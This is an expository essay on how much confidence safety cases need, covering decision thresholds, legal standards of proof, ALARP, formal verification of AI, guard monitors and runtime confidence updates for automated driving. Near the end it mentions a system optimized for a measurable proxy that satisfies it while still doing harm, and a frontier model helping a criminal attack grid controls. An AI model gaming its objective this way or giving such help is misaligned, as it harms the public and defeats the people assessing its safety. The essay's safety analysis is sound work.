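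### What practitioners use

Few engineers seem to use such calculations in real projects. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, who had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance and had worked on cases for cars, aircraft, railways, defence and other fields. All of them had used reviews, 12 had used defeaters and 9 had used checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system, while another 13 knew of such methods but had never done so.

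Thirteen participants viewed quantitative methods negatively, and one viewed them positively. Some doubted that engineers could turn their knowledge into reliable inputs. Others expected difficulty defending a figure such as 86% to a regulator. The one supporter found it useful to give experts a provisional probability and ask them to correct it.

Thirteen participants also said that assessing confidence, by any method, meant extra work, and 12 said there was too little guidance. One recent Dempster–Shafer method needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of an argument and three more for each claim above. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial case with about 500 nodes, which would need at least 1,500 numbers with this method.

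Most of the 19 participants supported confidence assessment in general. Seventeen said it had helped their past projects, and 16 thought it should be mandatory or recommended. One said that searching for defeaters had exposed about 25 problems that earlier safety cases had missed, roughly half of them hard to fix. But only six reported using confidence assessments to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 used them to communicate with managers and others.

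### Calculating with words

In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) respond to some of these complaints with a small programming language for confidence. Engineers describe their confidence in words such as "low" or "high", and the language represents each word as a fuzzy set, a range with gradual edges. In one example, confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 fully counts as "high", values between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.8 and 0.9 count partly, and values below 0.5 or above 0.9 don't count at all.

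Engineers also write the rules for combining confidence, in a form that reviewers can read. In an example about adaptive cruise control, one rule limits a claim about the software's behaviour to "high" confidence because inspecting the source code, however well, can't justify more on its own. A built-in rule averages several opinions on a scale from 0 ("zero") to 6 ("certain"), rounding down in the published example. "Medium" (3) and "very low" (1) average to "low" (2).

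The language can also include defeaters, each with its own level of confidence. The more credible a defeater is, the more it reduces confidence in its target. Before calculating anything, the software checks the engineers' rules against twelve principles for handling defeaters that Diemert, Weber and others published in 2024. In the cruise control example, refuting a single defeater can't raise confidence above "high" without further evidence. In 2025, Herd, Kelly and others published a way to add defeaters to subjective logic calculations.

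Engineers can rate their confidence more easily in words than in numbers, and readers are less likely to mistake the results for precise measurements. But the engineers still have to decide what range "high" covers and how the words combine, and two teams may decide differently. Diemert and Weber have tried their prototype only on a small part of an example safety case. They say they still need to study whether practitioners can use it and whether its results are trustworthy.

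### Vague words and false precision

Supporters of numbers point out that words can hide disagreement, as "fair chance" did before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Numbers also help when less critical systems need less assurance, as at the lower levels of DO-178C. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating how each reduction in evidence would affect confidence, instead of relying on judgment alone. Engineers can also use the calculations to compare two arguments or to see which subclaim most affects the result.

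Critics reply that a number can look more reliable than it is. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about how its rubber O-ring seals would behave in the cold. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, managers relied instead on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. One participant in Diemert and colleagues' study said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". A reader may also mistake 93% confidence in a safety claim for a 7% chance that the system will fail. Graydon and Holloway argue that an untested calculation may be riskier than an equally untested written judgment because people are more likely to trust the calculation.

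The historical examples don't settle the dispute. "Fair chance" might have misled fewer people with a number attached, but the number would not have made the estimate better founded. Challenger shows the danger of ignoring qualitative concerns when a calculation looks reassuring. In Assurance 2.0, assessors have to deal with such concerns before they calculate confidence, which should reduce that danger.

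Using numbers only for comparisons is safer than treating the final figure as a measurement, but even comparisons depend on the rule used to combine the numbers. If the engineers could raise only one of the three earlier subclaims (90%, 85% and 80%) by a percentage point, they would gain most by improving the weakest under the product rule, but the strongest under the rule for diverse subclaims. Choosing the wrong rule could therefore lead them to work on the wrong subclaim.

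Graydon and Holloway suggest three ways to test whether a method measures confidence. Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results. The method should also give similar results for different but equally acceptable arguments about the same system. And systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents. The first two tests need only volunteers and sample arguments. The third is much harder, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

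## From degrees of confidence to a yes-or-no decision

However assessors express their confidence, someone must decide whether to put the system into service. That decision is yes or no, so it requires a rule for how much confidence is enough.

### A threshold from gains and losses

The simplest rule weighs the gain from releasing a safe system against the loss from releasing an unsafe one. Let p be the probability that the system is safe. Compared with keeping it out of service, releasing it brings a net gain B if it is safe and a net loss H if it is not. The expected value of release is

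pB − (1 − p)H

which is positive if

p > H/(H + B)

Suppose that starting the reactor is worth £100 million if the shutdown system's top claim is true, and costs £1.9 billion on average if it is false. The confidence threshold for starting it is then 1.9/(1.9 + 0.1), or 95%. At 96% confidence, starting the reactor has an expected gain of £20 million, and at 94% it has an expected loss of £20 million.

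As H grows, the threshold approaches 100%. If H has no limit, the rule requires certainty, which no evidence can provide, so it forbids every release. If keeping the old shutdown system also carries some chance of an unlimited loss, both options have an infinite expected loss, and the rule can't be used to choose between them.

If H is merely unknown, the decision-maker can use its average. Suppose H has a 90% chance of being £1 billion and a 10% chance of being £100 billion. The average is £10.9 billion, which puts the threshold at 99.1%, whereas the most likely value alone would put it at 91%. Most of the average comes from the worst case, so people who disagree about that case will also disagree about the threshold.

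The rule also treats "unsafe" as a single condition. The top claim is false whether the pfd is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ or 0.1, but about 900 times as many missed shutdowns are expected at the higher value. If every missed shutdown causes the same loss, the expected loss depends on the average pfd, not on whether the claim is true.

Waiting to learn more is a third option. At 98% confidence, starting the reactor now is worth £60 million on average. Suppose another test would cost £10 million, including the delay, and would show for certain whether the top claim is true. Testing first would be worth £88 million on average, because the operator would start the reactor only if it was safe. Real tests are less conclusive, but the example shows that more evidence can be worth gathering even after confidence passes the threshold. Further evidence has some value for the decision if it could change it. The condition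 that no further evidence could change the decision is roughly what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility.

### When confidence counts as belief

A safety case needs thresholds for individual claims as well as for the final decision, because assessors have to accept claims before they can reason from them. The Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, is the view that belief is confidence above some threshold. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Smith says that many philosophers hold a similar view of justified belief, but rejects it. The Lockean thesis fits the way assessors mark evidence as "accepted", but it leads to two well-known paradoxes.

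Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox in 1961. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one guaranteed winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. If the threshold for belief is 95%, a rational person believes of each ticket that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that every ticket will lose, which contradicts the known fact that one will win. A higher threshold doesn't help, because a large enough lottery recreates the problem.

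In the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, an author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some of her statements are probably false. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

A large safety case has the same problem as the book. Suppose it rests on 300 claims, each with 99% support, and the doubts about them are independent. An assessor with a 95% threshold accepts every claim and deduces the top claim from them. But the assessor should expect about three of the 300 to be false, and the chance that all of them are true is only about 5%. The top claim may still be true, but the argument doesn't show that it is.

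Both paradoxes assume that anyone who rationally believes several statements should also believe all of them together. Some philosophers reject this assumption, but users of Assurance 2.0 can't easily do so, because a deductive step requires anyone who accepts all the subclaims to accept the claim. They could raise the threshold as the case grows, but 95% confidence that all 300 claims are true would require about 99.98% confidence in each, which few kinds of evidence can support.

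A better solution is to distinguish acceptance from belief. Assessors can treat a claim as true while they check the reasoning, and separately record how much they doubt it. Bloomfield and Rushby do something like this when they assess soundness first, then probabilities and residual doubts.

### The cost of error as part of the standard of evidence

The release rule makes the required confidence depend on H and B, which are partly judgments about what matters. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make such judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. No hypothesis is completely verified, so the scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner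 also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

One objection is that scientists can report a probability and let others decide whether it is high enough. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability of 96% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 96%. This reply is weak because an assessor can give 96% as a best estimate without treating the figure as settled.

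Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes the stronger argument that scientists take such risks long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 seven pathologists could not agree about some of the slides and decided by majority vote. Counting every borderline growth as cancer would tend to exaggerate the danger and lead to unnecessary regulation, while counting none would tend to hide a real danger. The pathologists could not avoid this choice by judging the slides blind, because the higher doses caused other visible damage that could reveal which rats had received dioxins.

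Safety engineers face similar choices. If the shutdown software sends its signal slightly late in a test, someone has to record the result as a pass or a failure. If the testers count every borderline response as a pass, a regulator who sees only the final confidence figure cannot correct for it.

Philosophers disagree about who should weigh the consequences. Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin thought the people who use scientific results should do it. Douglas answers that scientists' statements carry authority and have foreseeable effects, so scientists share responsibility for the harm if those statements are wrong. Users also never hear about many of the borderline choices scientists make.

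In a safety case, the developer should not set the threshold alone, because other people would bear much of the loss. Suppose the company in the reactor example would receive the whole £100 million gain but pay only £400 million of the £1.9 billion loss. Its own threshold would be 400/(400 + 100), or 80%, instead of 95%. Rushby observes that regulators, insurers and other stakeholders generally set the limit on acceptable risk, and that they consider public perception as well as objective danger. People especially dread risks that are involuntary, outside their control and able to harm many at once. How much weight to give this dread is a value judgment, and a regulator who answers to the public has a better claim to make it than an engineer.

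Engineers and assessors still have to explain the choices they made. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that an evaluation end with a "sentencing statement", which records how the evaluators understand the system, what they think of the case, and their decision on deployment. This statement would be a sensible place to give the threshold, the reasons for it, and how the testers treated borderline results.

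### What courts require

Courts also have to turn uncertain evidence into a verdict, and they have named standards for doing so. Lawyers and philosophers often translate these into probabilities, as Gardiner, in *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, explains before proposing an alternative:

| Standard | Typical use | Common translation |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities, or preponderance of evidence | Civil cases | More than 50% |
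| Clear and convincing evidence | Some US cases, such as commitment to a mental institution | About 70–75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal cases | About 90–95% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) derives such thresholds in the same way as the release rule. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the threshold is 50%. If the probabilities are accurate, a 90% threshold means that at most 10% of convictions are wrong, and the share may be much lower if most convicted defendants have a probability of guilt well above 90%.

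On this reasoning, the threshold should vary from case to case, but the law applies the same criminal standard to war crimes and petty theft. Ross (2024), in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, points out an awkward result of setting the standard by consequences alone. If murderers were especially likely to reoffend and long sentences especially good at deterring them, it could be right to convict for murder on weaker evidence than for petty theft. Ross thinks that a criminal conviction also expresses blame, so the evidence must be strong enough for the community to believe that the accused is guilty. He contrasts this with quarantine in a deadly epidemic, which might be acceptable for people with only a 50% chance of being infected.

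Refusing to approve a reactor is more like quarantine than punishment, because it manages a risk without blaming anyone. Ross's reason for limiting the role of consequences therefore doesn't apply, and regulators can require more confidence in a reactor's safety than in a lift's.

Courts are also reluctant to rely on bare statistics, even when the statistics make a claim very likely. In 1941 a bus forced Massachusetts driver Betty Smith into a parked car. She didn't get a clear look at the bus, but only one company ran a line on that street, so the bus was probably its. She sued the company and lost, although the civil standard seemed to require only that her claim be more likely true than not.

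Philosophers have made the puzzle clearer with invented cases. In one, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of them has paid. Joe is among the 100, and nothing else is known about him. He is 99% likely to be a thief, yet it would seem wrong to convict him. A court might convict him on an eyewitness's word, supported by a stolen television found in his home, even if this evidence made his guilt less than 99% likely. Some defenders of probability reply that the preference for witnesses is a bias, since witnesses are often unreliable. Most philosophers who write about the puzzle have instead tried to explain why the two kinds of evidence differ.

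### Ruling out ways to be wrong

According to Smith, when good evidence turns out to be wrong, the error needs an explanation. If an eyewitness wrongly reports that Joe stole a television, something must account for the false report, such as a lie or a mistaken identity. If Joe turns out to be the one customer who paid, there is nothing to explain, because someone had to be that customer. Smith proposes that a verdict requires evidence whose errors would need an explanation.

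In a safety case, this standard would seem to reject test results as proof that a program's failure rate is below a given level, although they are some of the best evidence available. If static analysis shows that the shutdown program cannot halt and the program halts anyway, there must be an explanation, such as a fault in the tool. But software that makes a wrong decision on one demand in 20,000 has about an 8% chance of passing 50,000 tests by luck, and luck needs no further explanation. Courts may have a reason for caution that safety assessors lack, because Smith thinks that condemning Joe on the statistics would wrong him, whereas estimating a program's failure rate from tests does not wrong the program.

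Gardiner's account transfers better. She argues that evidence proves a claim only if it rules out the relevant alternatives, which are the ways the claim could be false that a court cannot properly ignore. Under a higher standard, these include more remote possibilities. Suppose someone claims that a builder agreed to do some work. A signed contract rules out an ordinary misunderstanding, which may be enough in a civil case. The clear and convincing standard might also require evidence that nobody forged the signature, such as a secretary's statement that the builder intended to sign that day. To remove all reasonable doubt, the claimant might need a notary's record, in case the secretary was part of a plot. Even then, the court can ignore the possibility of an invisible conspiracy involving the whole city.

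The philosopher Sarah Moss also uses relevant alternatives. She argues that a belief about a probability can be knowledge, and that legal proof requires such knowledge. In the television case, a court that has only the statistics can't rule out that Joe is the exception, so it doesn't know that he is guilty.

Gardiner's approach suggests how a yes-or-no standard for safety cases could become stricter as the stakes rise. Assessors of a low-risk system might have to rule out only common faults, while assessors of a reactor would also have to rule out unusual combinations of delays. This would help answer Rushby's open question of how the search for doubts should vary with risk. But Gardiner gives no procedure for deciding how remote an alternative is, so two assessors could disagree about which alternatives must be ruled out.

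Gardiner's standard also differs from indefeasibility when everyone has overlooked the same hazard, because indefeasibility depends on what assessors can imagine. For Gardiner, whether an alternative is relevant depends largely on what tends to happen. If police officers often plant evidence, the possibility that they did so is a source of reasonable doubt, whether or not a juror thinks of it. Similarly, if sensors of a certain type often fail, a safety case that ignores such failures is inadequate even if no reviewer noticed the gap. This is a better account of what a safety case ought to achieve, but assessors can apply it only to the alternatives they know about.

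Cases that rest on bare statistics also show that stability alone is not enough for proof. Some defenders of probability have suggested that a verdict should withstand further evidence, which is close to indefeasibility. But according to the encyclopedia, no further evidence could exist in some of the puzzle cases, and this doesn't make the statistics any more convincing. An assessor who says that nothing would change the decision should therefore also be able to say which ways of being wrong the evidence has ruled out.

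### ALARP and the burden of proof

British safety law adds a different kind of test. To show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), an operator has to compare the system with safer versions of itself. The operator must adopt a safer version unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate, a rule that dates from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949).

Suppose engineers could add a second set of breakers to the shutdown system, so that either set could cut the power. The new breakers would cost £6 million and reduce the expected loss from accidents by £2 million, so they would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator might still have to install them, because a cost of three times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. There is no general agreement on what multiple counts as grossly disproportionate.

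A system can therefore meet its numerical target and still fail the ALARP test because a worthwhile improvement is available. The reverse can also happen. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, treats some risks as too great to accept whatever the benefit, even if reducing them would be very expensive. It does not usually ask for further action on very small risks, though the duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies.

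The European Commission challenged this approach in court. A European directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work, and the Commission argued that British law weakened this absolute duty by adding "so far as is reasonably practicable". The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007, so Britain could keep its graded duty.

The operator bears the burden of proof. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a defendant accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Likewise, the operator of a nuclear plant has to show that the plant is safe enough, and the regulators who review its safety case don't have to show that the plant is dangerous.

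The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. A lack of evidence normally leads to acquittal in a criminal trial, but it should lead to refusal when a reactor is awaiting approval. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" in effect reversed the burden, because it left anyone who doubted the aircraft to prove that it was dangerous.

### Approvals between yes and no

A regulator who is not confident enough to give full approval can still give a more limited approval. Conditions and limits on use change the gains and losses, and therefore the threshold. Suppose assessors are 90% confident in the shutdown system, which is below the 95% threshold for full approval. Running the reactor at low power for six months would gain £10 million if the top claim is true and lose an average of £50 million if it is false. The threshold for this limited approval is 50/(50 + 10), or about 83%,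 so the regulator could grant it.

The FAA has relaxed such limits through a series of yes-or-no decisions as evidence from experience accumulated. It used to require most twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes' flight of a suitable airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 it began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft and airlines that met additional requirements, including good engine reliability, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180 minutes.

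Time limits on approval work in a similar way. They suit aircraft, for which Rushby suggests a first period of about six months, because a new aircraft type makes many flights in that time and each adds to the evidence for the next period. A reactor that needs an emergency shutdown once a year would probably test its shutdown system once or not at all in six months, so a short approval would reduce the public's exposure to the risk but provide little evidence about the system.

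Time-limited approval also depends on the regulator's willingness to end it. Once people rely on a system, withdrawing approval is more disruptive than refusing it would have been, and the operator may argue that nothing has gone wrong so far. Under a permanent approval, the regulator has to justify withdrawal, so a fixed expiry date helps by shifting the burden to the operator, who has to justify continuing.

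## Machine-learned systems: formal proof, guards and graded cases

A conventional safety case depends on engineers being able to say what a system should do and explain how it does it. Developers of a machine-learned system train a program on many examples, adjusting millions of internal numbers until its answers are good enough, and nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Some researchers want to keep a binary standard for such systems, either by proving them safe or by surrounding the learned part with simpler equipment that engineers can check in the usual way. Safety cases for automated driving rely more on degrees of confidence, which can change while the cars are in use.

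### What the classical case loses

The shutdown software has a short specification. It must signal a shutdown whenever the core temperature passes the limit. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for software that finds pedestrians in camera images, because it would have to define in pixels what every possible pedestrian looks like. Developers use labelled pictures instead, so they can count the software's mistakes on a test set but can't verify it against a full specification.

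DO-178C is much less effective for machine-learned systems. Developers can't trace a requirement to particular numbers in a neural network, the usual kind of learned program. Test coverage is also less informative, because a network performs much the same arithmetic on every picture. One test may execute every statement in the program and show almost nothing about how the network will treat the next picture.

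Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for learned ones. This lack of understanding also undermines indefeasibility, because assessors who can't explain why a network got 10,000 pictures right can easily imagine changing their minds after the next one.

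*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems. First, many tasks have no settled right answer to test against, so developers argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which may never have been formally assessed either. Second, an organisation may build its product on another company's model, which can change without notice, so evidence gathered a month ago may describe a version that is no longer running.

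### Proof relative to a model of the world

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building AI systems from parts that provably meet their specifications, starting with sensors and memory chips. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) places this proposal in a wider family of methods that need three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in every situation the model allows, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

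For a car approaching a pedestrian standing at the kerb, the specification might be that the car never hits him. The world model has to cover both the car's brakes and the pedestrian, whose behaviour nobody can predict exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

Suppose the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 15 metres to stop from 36 km/h and 5 metres from 18 km/h. If the pedestrian in the model can step out when the car is 5 metres away, the proof fails for any car that gets that close at more than 18 km/h. The engineers could allow higher speeds by assuming that pedestrians look before they cross, but the guarantee would then not cover pedestrians who don't look.

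Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Weakest | Intermediate | Most ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the system is safe in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
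| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated searches for inputs that cause failure | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The proof can be useful even if it is unreadable, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it. The learned part can also remain a black box, as long as the verifier can establish that the learned part's outputs are safe.

The result can be binary relative to the world model, but whether the model fits the world is still a matter of degree. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

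(1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee for that hour is about 96.5%. To reach aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and nobody could demonstrate that by testing.

### The critics' answer, and results so far

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argues, engineers could hardly measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world.

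Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They say that a perfect theory of physics would not by itself reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. But they argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. As with Rushby's side-claim about hazards, making the assumptions explicit helps people test them but doesn't reduce the doubt about them.

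They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. But people might still not understand such a model well enough to audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect that models of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity.

Specifications are also hard to write. Engineers can state that a car must not hit anyone, even though they can't define correct pedestrian detection. A formal rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to write. Engineers could substitute something measurable for harm, but a system optimized only for the substitute may satisfy it and still do harm.

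Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, considers such limits fundamental, not merely practical. One of his arguments is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method for solving them. This may be less of a barrier than it sounds. Chip designers routinely solve large NP-complete problems, because the hardest cases seldom arise in practice.

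In the comments on Dickson's essay, one of Tegmark's collaborators replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their own systems to be verifiable. He hoped rapid progress in automated theorem proving would make many safety applications possible. Another commenter, who strongly supports software that comes with its own proofs, still found the proposals "wildly unrealistic". Better theorem provers would help with the verifier. AI might also draft world models and specifications, but people would still have to judge whether the drafts described the right things.

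The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, criticises one proposal because it would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't regard this as a substitute for work on AI safety.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a neural network that learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what it had learned into a Python program, and a formal proof showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has a complete specification, and the proof needs no model of the outside world, so the hardest parts of the problem don't arise.

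Dalrymple led a much larger effort, the Safeguarded AI programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a team to develop machine learning for the programme because frontier models were improving so fast that it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has expanded its work on general tools and moved its applied work towards cybersecurity. Under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, the programme aims for quantitative safety assurances in areas such as balancing an electricity grid and designing clinical trials. A grid is much easier to model than a city street, so the narrower aim is sensible. But ARIA changed course because of a forecast about AI progress, and that forecast is not evidence that anyone can obtain strong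 guarantees for complex systems.

### Guards around a learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed-safe AI "speculative" and prefer to trust the learned component as little as possible. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they describe the goal as "safe use of AI", not "safe AI". Under their "dependability perspective", a simpler component called a guard monitors the learned one and overrides it before it can do harm. If the guard is a conventional device, engineers can write an ordinary safety case for it.

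Suppose a learned program controls the reactor's power. The shutdown system can act as its guard, because it measures the core temperature itself and drops the control rods whatever the program does. If the program overheats the core ten times a year and the shutdown system's pfd is 10⁻⁴, the expected rate of missed shutdowns is

10 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³ per year

or about one in a thousand years. The operator doesn't need to understand how the program works, only how often it causes a demand, which operating records can show.

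The program could still weaken the case by creating demands unlike those in the guard's tests. For example, if it made the core heat up faster than any earlier fault had, the 1.8-second delay before the rods start to fall might be too long.

Guards work well when a simple measurement reveals the danger and the system has a safe state to fall back on, but a self-driving car often has neither. A guard that prevents collisions needs the positions of other road users, which the car normally estimates with machine learning. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) maintain that nobody can assure the accuracy of a picture of the world built this way. Engineers may be able to prove that the guard brakes in time for every pedestrian the sensors detect, but the proof doesn't cover pedestrians the sensors miss. Guaranteed-safe methods have the same gap if they assume the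 car's perception is accurate.

Switching off the learned part isn't always safe either, since a car on a motorway still needs steering. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore add a backup system that brings the car to a safe state when monitors detect that the world model no longer applies. The backup would have fewer safety rules and rely on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will depend on learned perception, and they try to reduce the trust this requires, for example by using diverse sensors and several layers of defence. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If the radar misses a tenth of the obstacles that the camera misses, perhaps because both work poorly in heavy rain, the rate is one in 10,000, which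 is a hundred times higher. The guard may brake according to a fixed rule, but confidence in its perception is still a matter of degree.

### Graded cases for automated driving

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, applies safety cases to machine-learned systems. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) reports that the standard treats an argument as valid if evidence supports every claim and the evidence rests on factual, objective data. Assurance 2.0 is stricter because it also requires deductive steps.

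UL 4600 also attaches "safety performance indicators" to claims. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold counts as a violation of the claim. Lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, measure harm or failures that have already happened. Leading indicators, such as the number of objects the car classifies with low confidence, may give earlier warning. Each threshold is binary, but the trend in the measurements can show that a claim is weakening before it fails.

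A separate international document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with the safety of AI in road vehicles.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, aims to show the "absence of unreasonable risk". Like ALARP, this standard allows some risk to remain and requires a judgment about how much is reasonable. Waymo also assesses how credible the safety case itself is, since a car might be safe even though the case for it is poor. Hawkins and colleagues proposed the confidence argument for a similar purpose.

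Comparisons between Waymo's crash rates and those of human drivers can support part of the case. They take fewer miles to become informative for common crashes than for rare ones. If people have a certain kind of crash once in a million miles, about three million miles without one would show with 95% confidence that Waymo's cars do at least as well. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 275 million miles without one. A good record on minor crashes is by itself weak evidence about fatal ones, which may have different causes.

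Small samples are easy to overrate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that after a million safe miles without intervention by a test driver, the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. A car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so the result gives only 63% confidence that the true rate is lower.

A comparison with human drivers must also match the roads, the weather and the types of crash that people report. Even then, the result covers only the places where the cars drove and the software they used, and a good average can hide a rare situation that the cars handle badly. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention that people may drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them, which could make old results misleading.

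### Updating confidence while the system runs

Under a purely qualitative method, a violated indicator either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged, and months of good performance do not directly affect the argument. Herd and Heinemann instead use subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, so that confidence can rise and fall.

Herd and Heinemann use the example of a neural network that detects traffic cones so that a car can recognise roadworks. In tests before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%. This gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim about the network's performance, with almost no uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty because the test data may not have been good enough.

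Once the car is driving, a monitor checks each camera frame and counts it as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the method turns the numbers of good and bad frames into an opinion and combines it with the existing one. It first adds the new evidence to the old, which reduces uncertainty. If there were violations, it then moves part of the belief to disbelief as an immediate penalty.

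Suppose belief in the claim starts at 0.80, with the rest uncertain, and three of the next ten frames are bad. Those ten frames alone give a disbelief of 3/12, or 0.25, so the penalty moves a quarter of the belief:

| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ten frames | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| After adding seven good frames and three bad ones | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| After the penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

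Ten good frames would have raised belief to 0.90. After the bad result, it takes three sets of ten good frames to bring belief back above 0.80.

Herd and Heinemann tried the method in a driving simulator. In one scenario the network misjudged several cones, probably because the cones hid one another. Belief in the claim fell and then slowly recovered, but ended lower than it began. In a scenario without violations, belief rose. A short night-time drive left more uncertainty because it provided too little evidence.

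Herd and Heinemann impose the immediate penalty deliberately and acknowledge that it departs from Bayesian updating. The penalty can be very large when the earlier evidence is strong. Without the extra uncertainty, the same three bad frames would cut belief in the cone detector from 0.96 to 0.72, as if about 585 past successes had turned into failures. Restoring it to 0.95 would take more than 1,100 clean sets of ten frames. The number is therefore better understood as an alarm than as the probability that the claim is true.

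The monitor can also overstate how well the network detects cones. It counts a frame without any cones as a success, so driving where there are no cones raises confidence in cone detection. It also counts a frame as a success when the network misses 40% of the cones, although the network did far better in the original tests. A better monitor would ignore frames without cones and use a threshold closer to the claimed performance.

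The method also assumes that successive sets of frames are independent, but the same badly placed cones may stay in the camera's view for several seconds. On a real road, the car also can't count the cones it has missed, because unlike the simulator it has no record of where every cone is. It would need an indirect sign of trouble, such as a disagreement between its sensors.

Herd and Heinemann suggest that a fleet operator could use the results to decide when to add human supervision, avoid certain situations or retrain the network. Such actions need a threshold, for example a maximum level of disbelief. The operator could prevent constant switching by acting only when a fall in confidence lasts for a minimum time or number of observations. A longer wait would mean fewer false alarms but more driving with a detector that might have stopped working.

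## Safety arguments for frontier AI models

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are harder to assess than a learned component in a car. Engineers know what a car is for and how it can hurt people, but users may ask a frontier model for almost anything. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover the model's capabilities only after training it. The model may also be most dangerous when it works well, for example when it helps a criminal break into the controls of a power grid.

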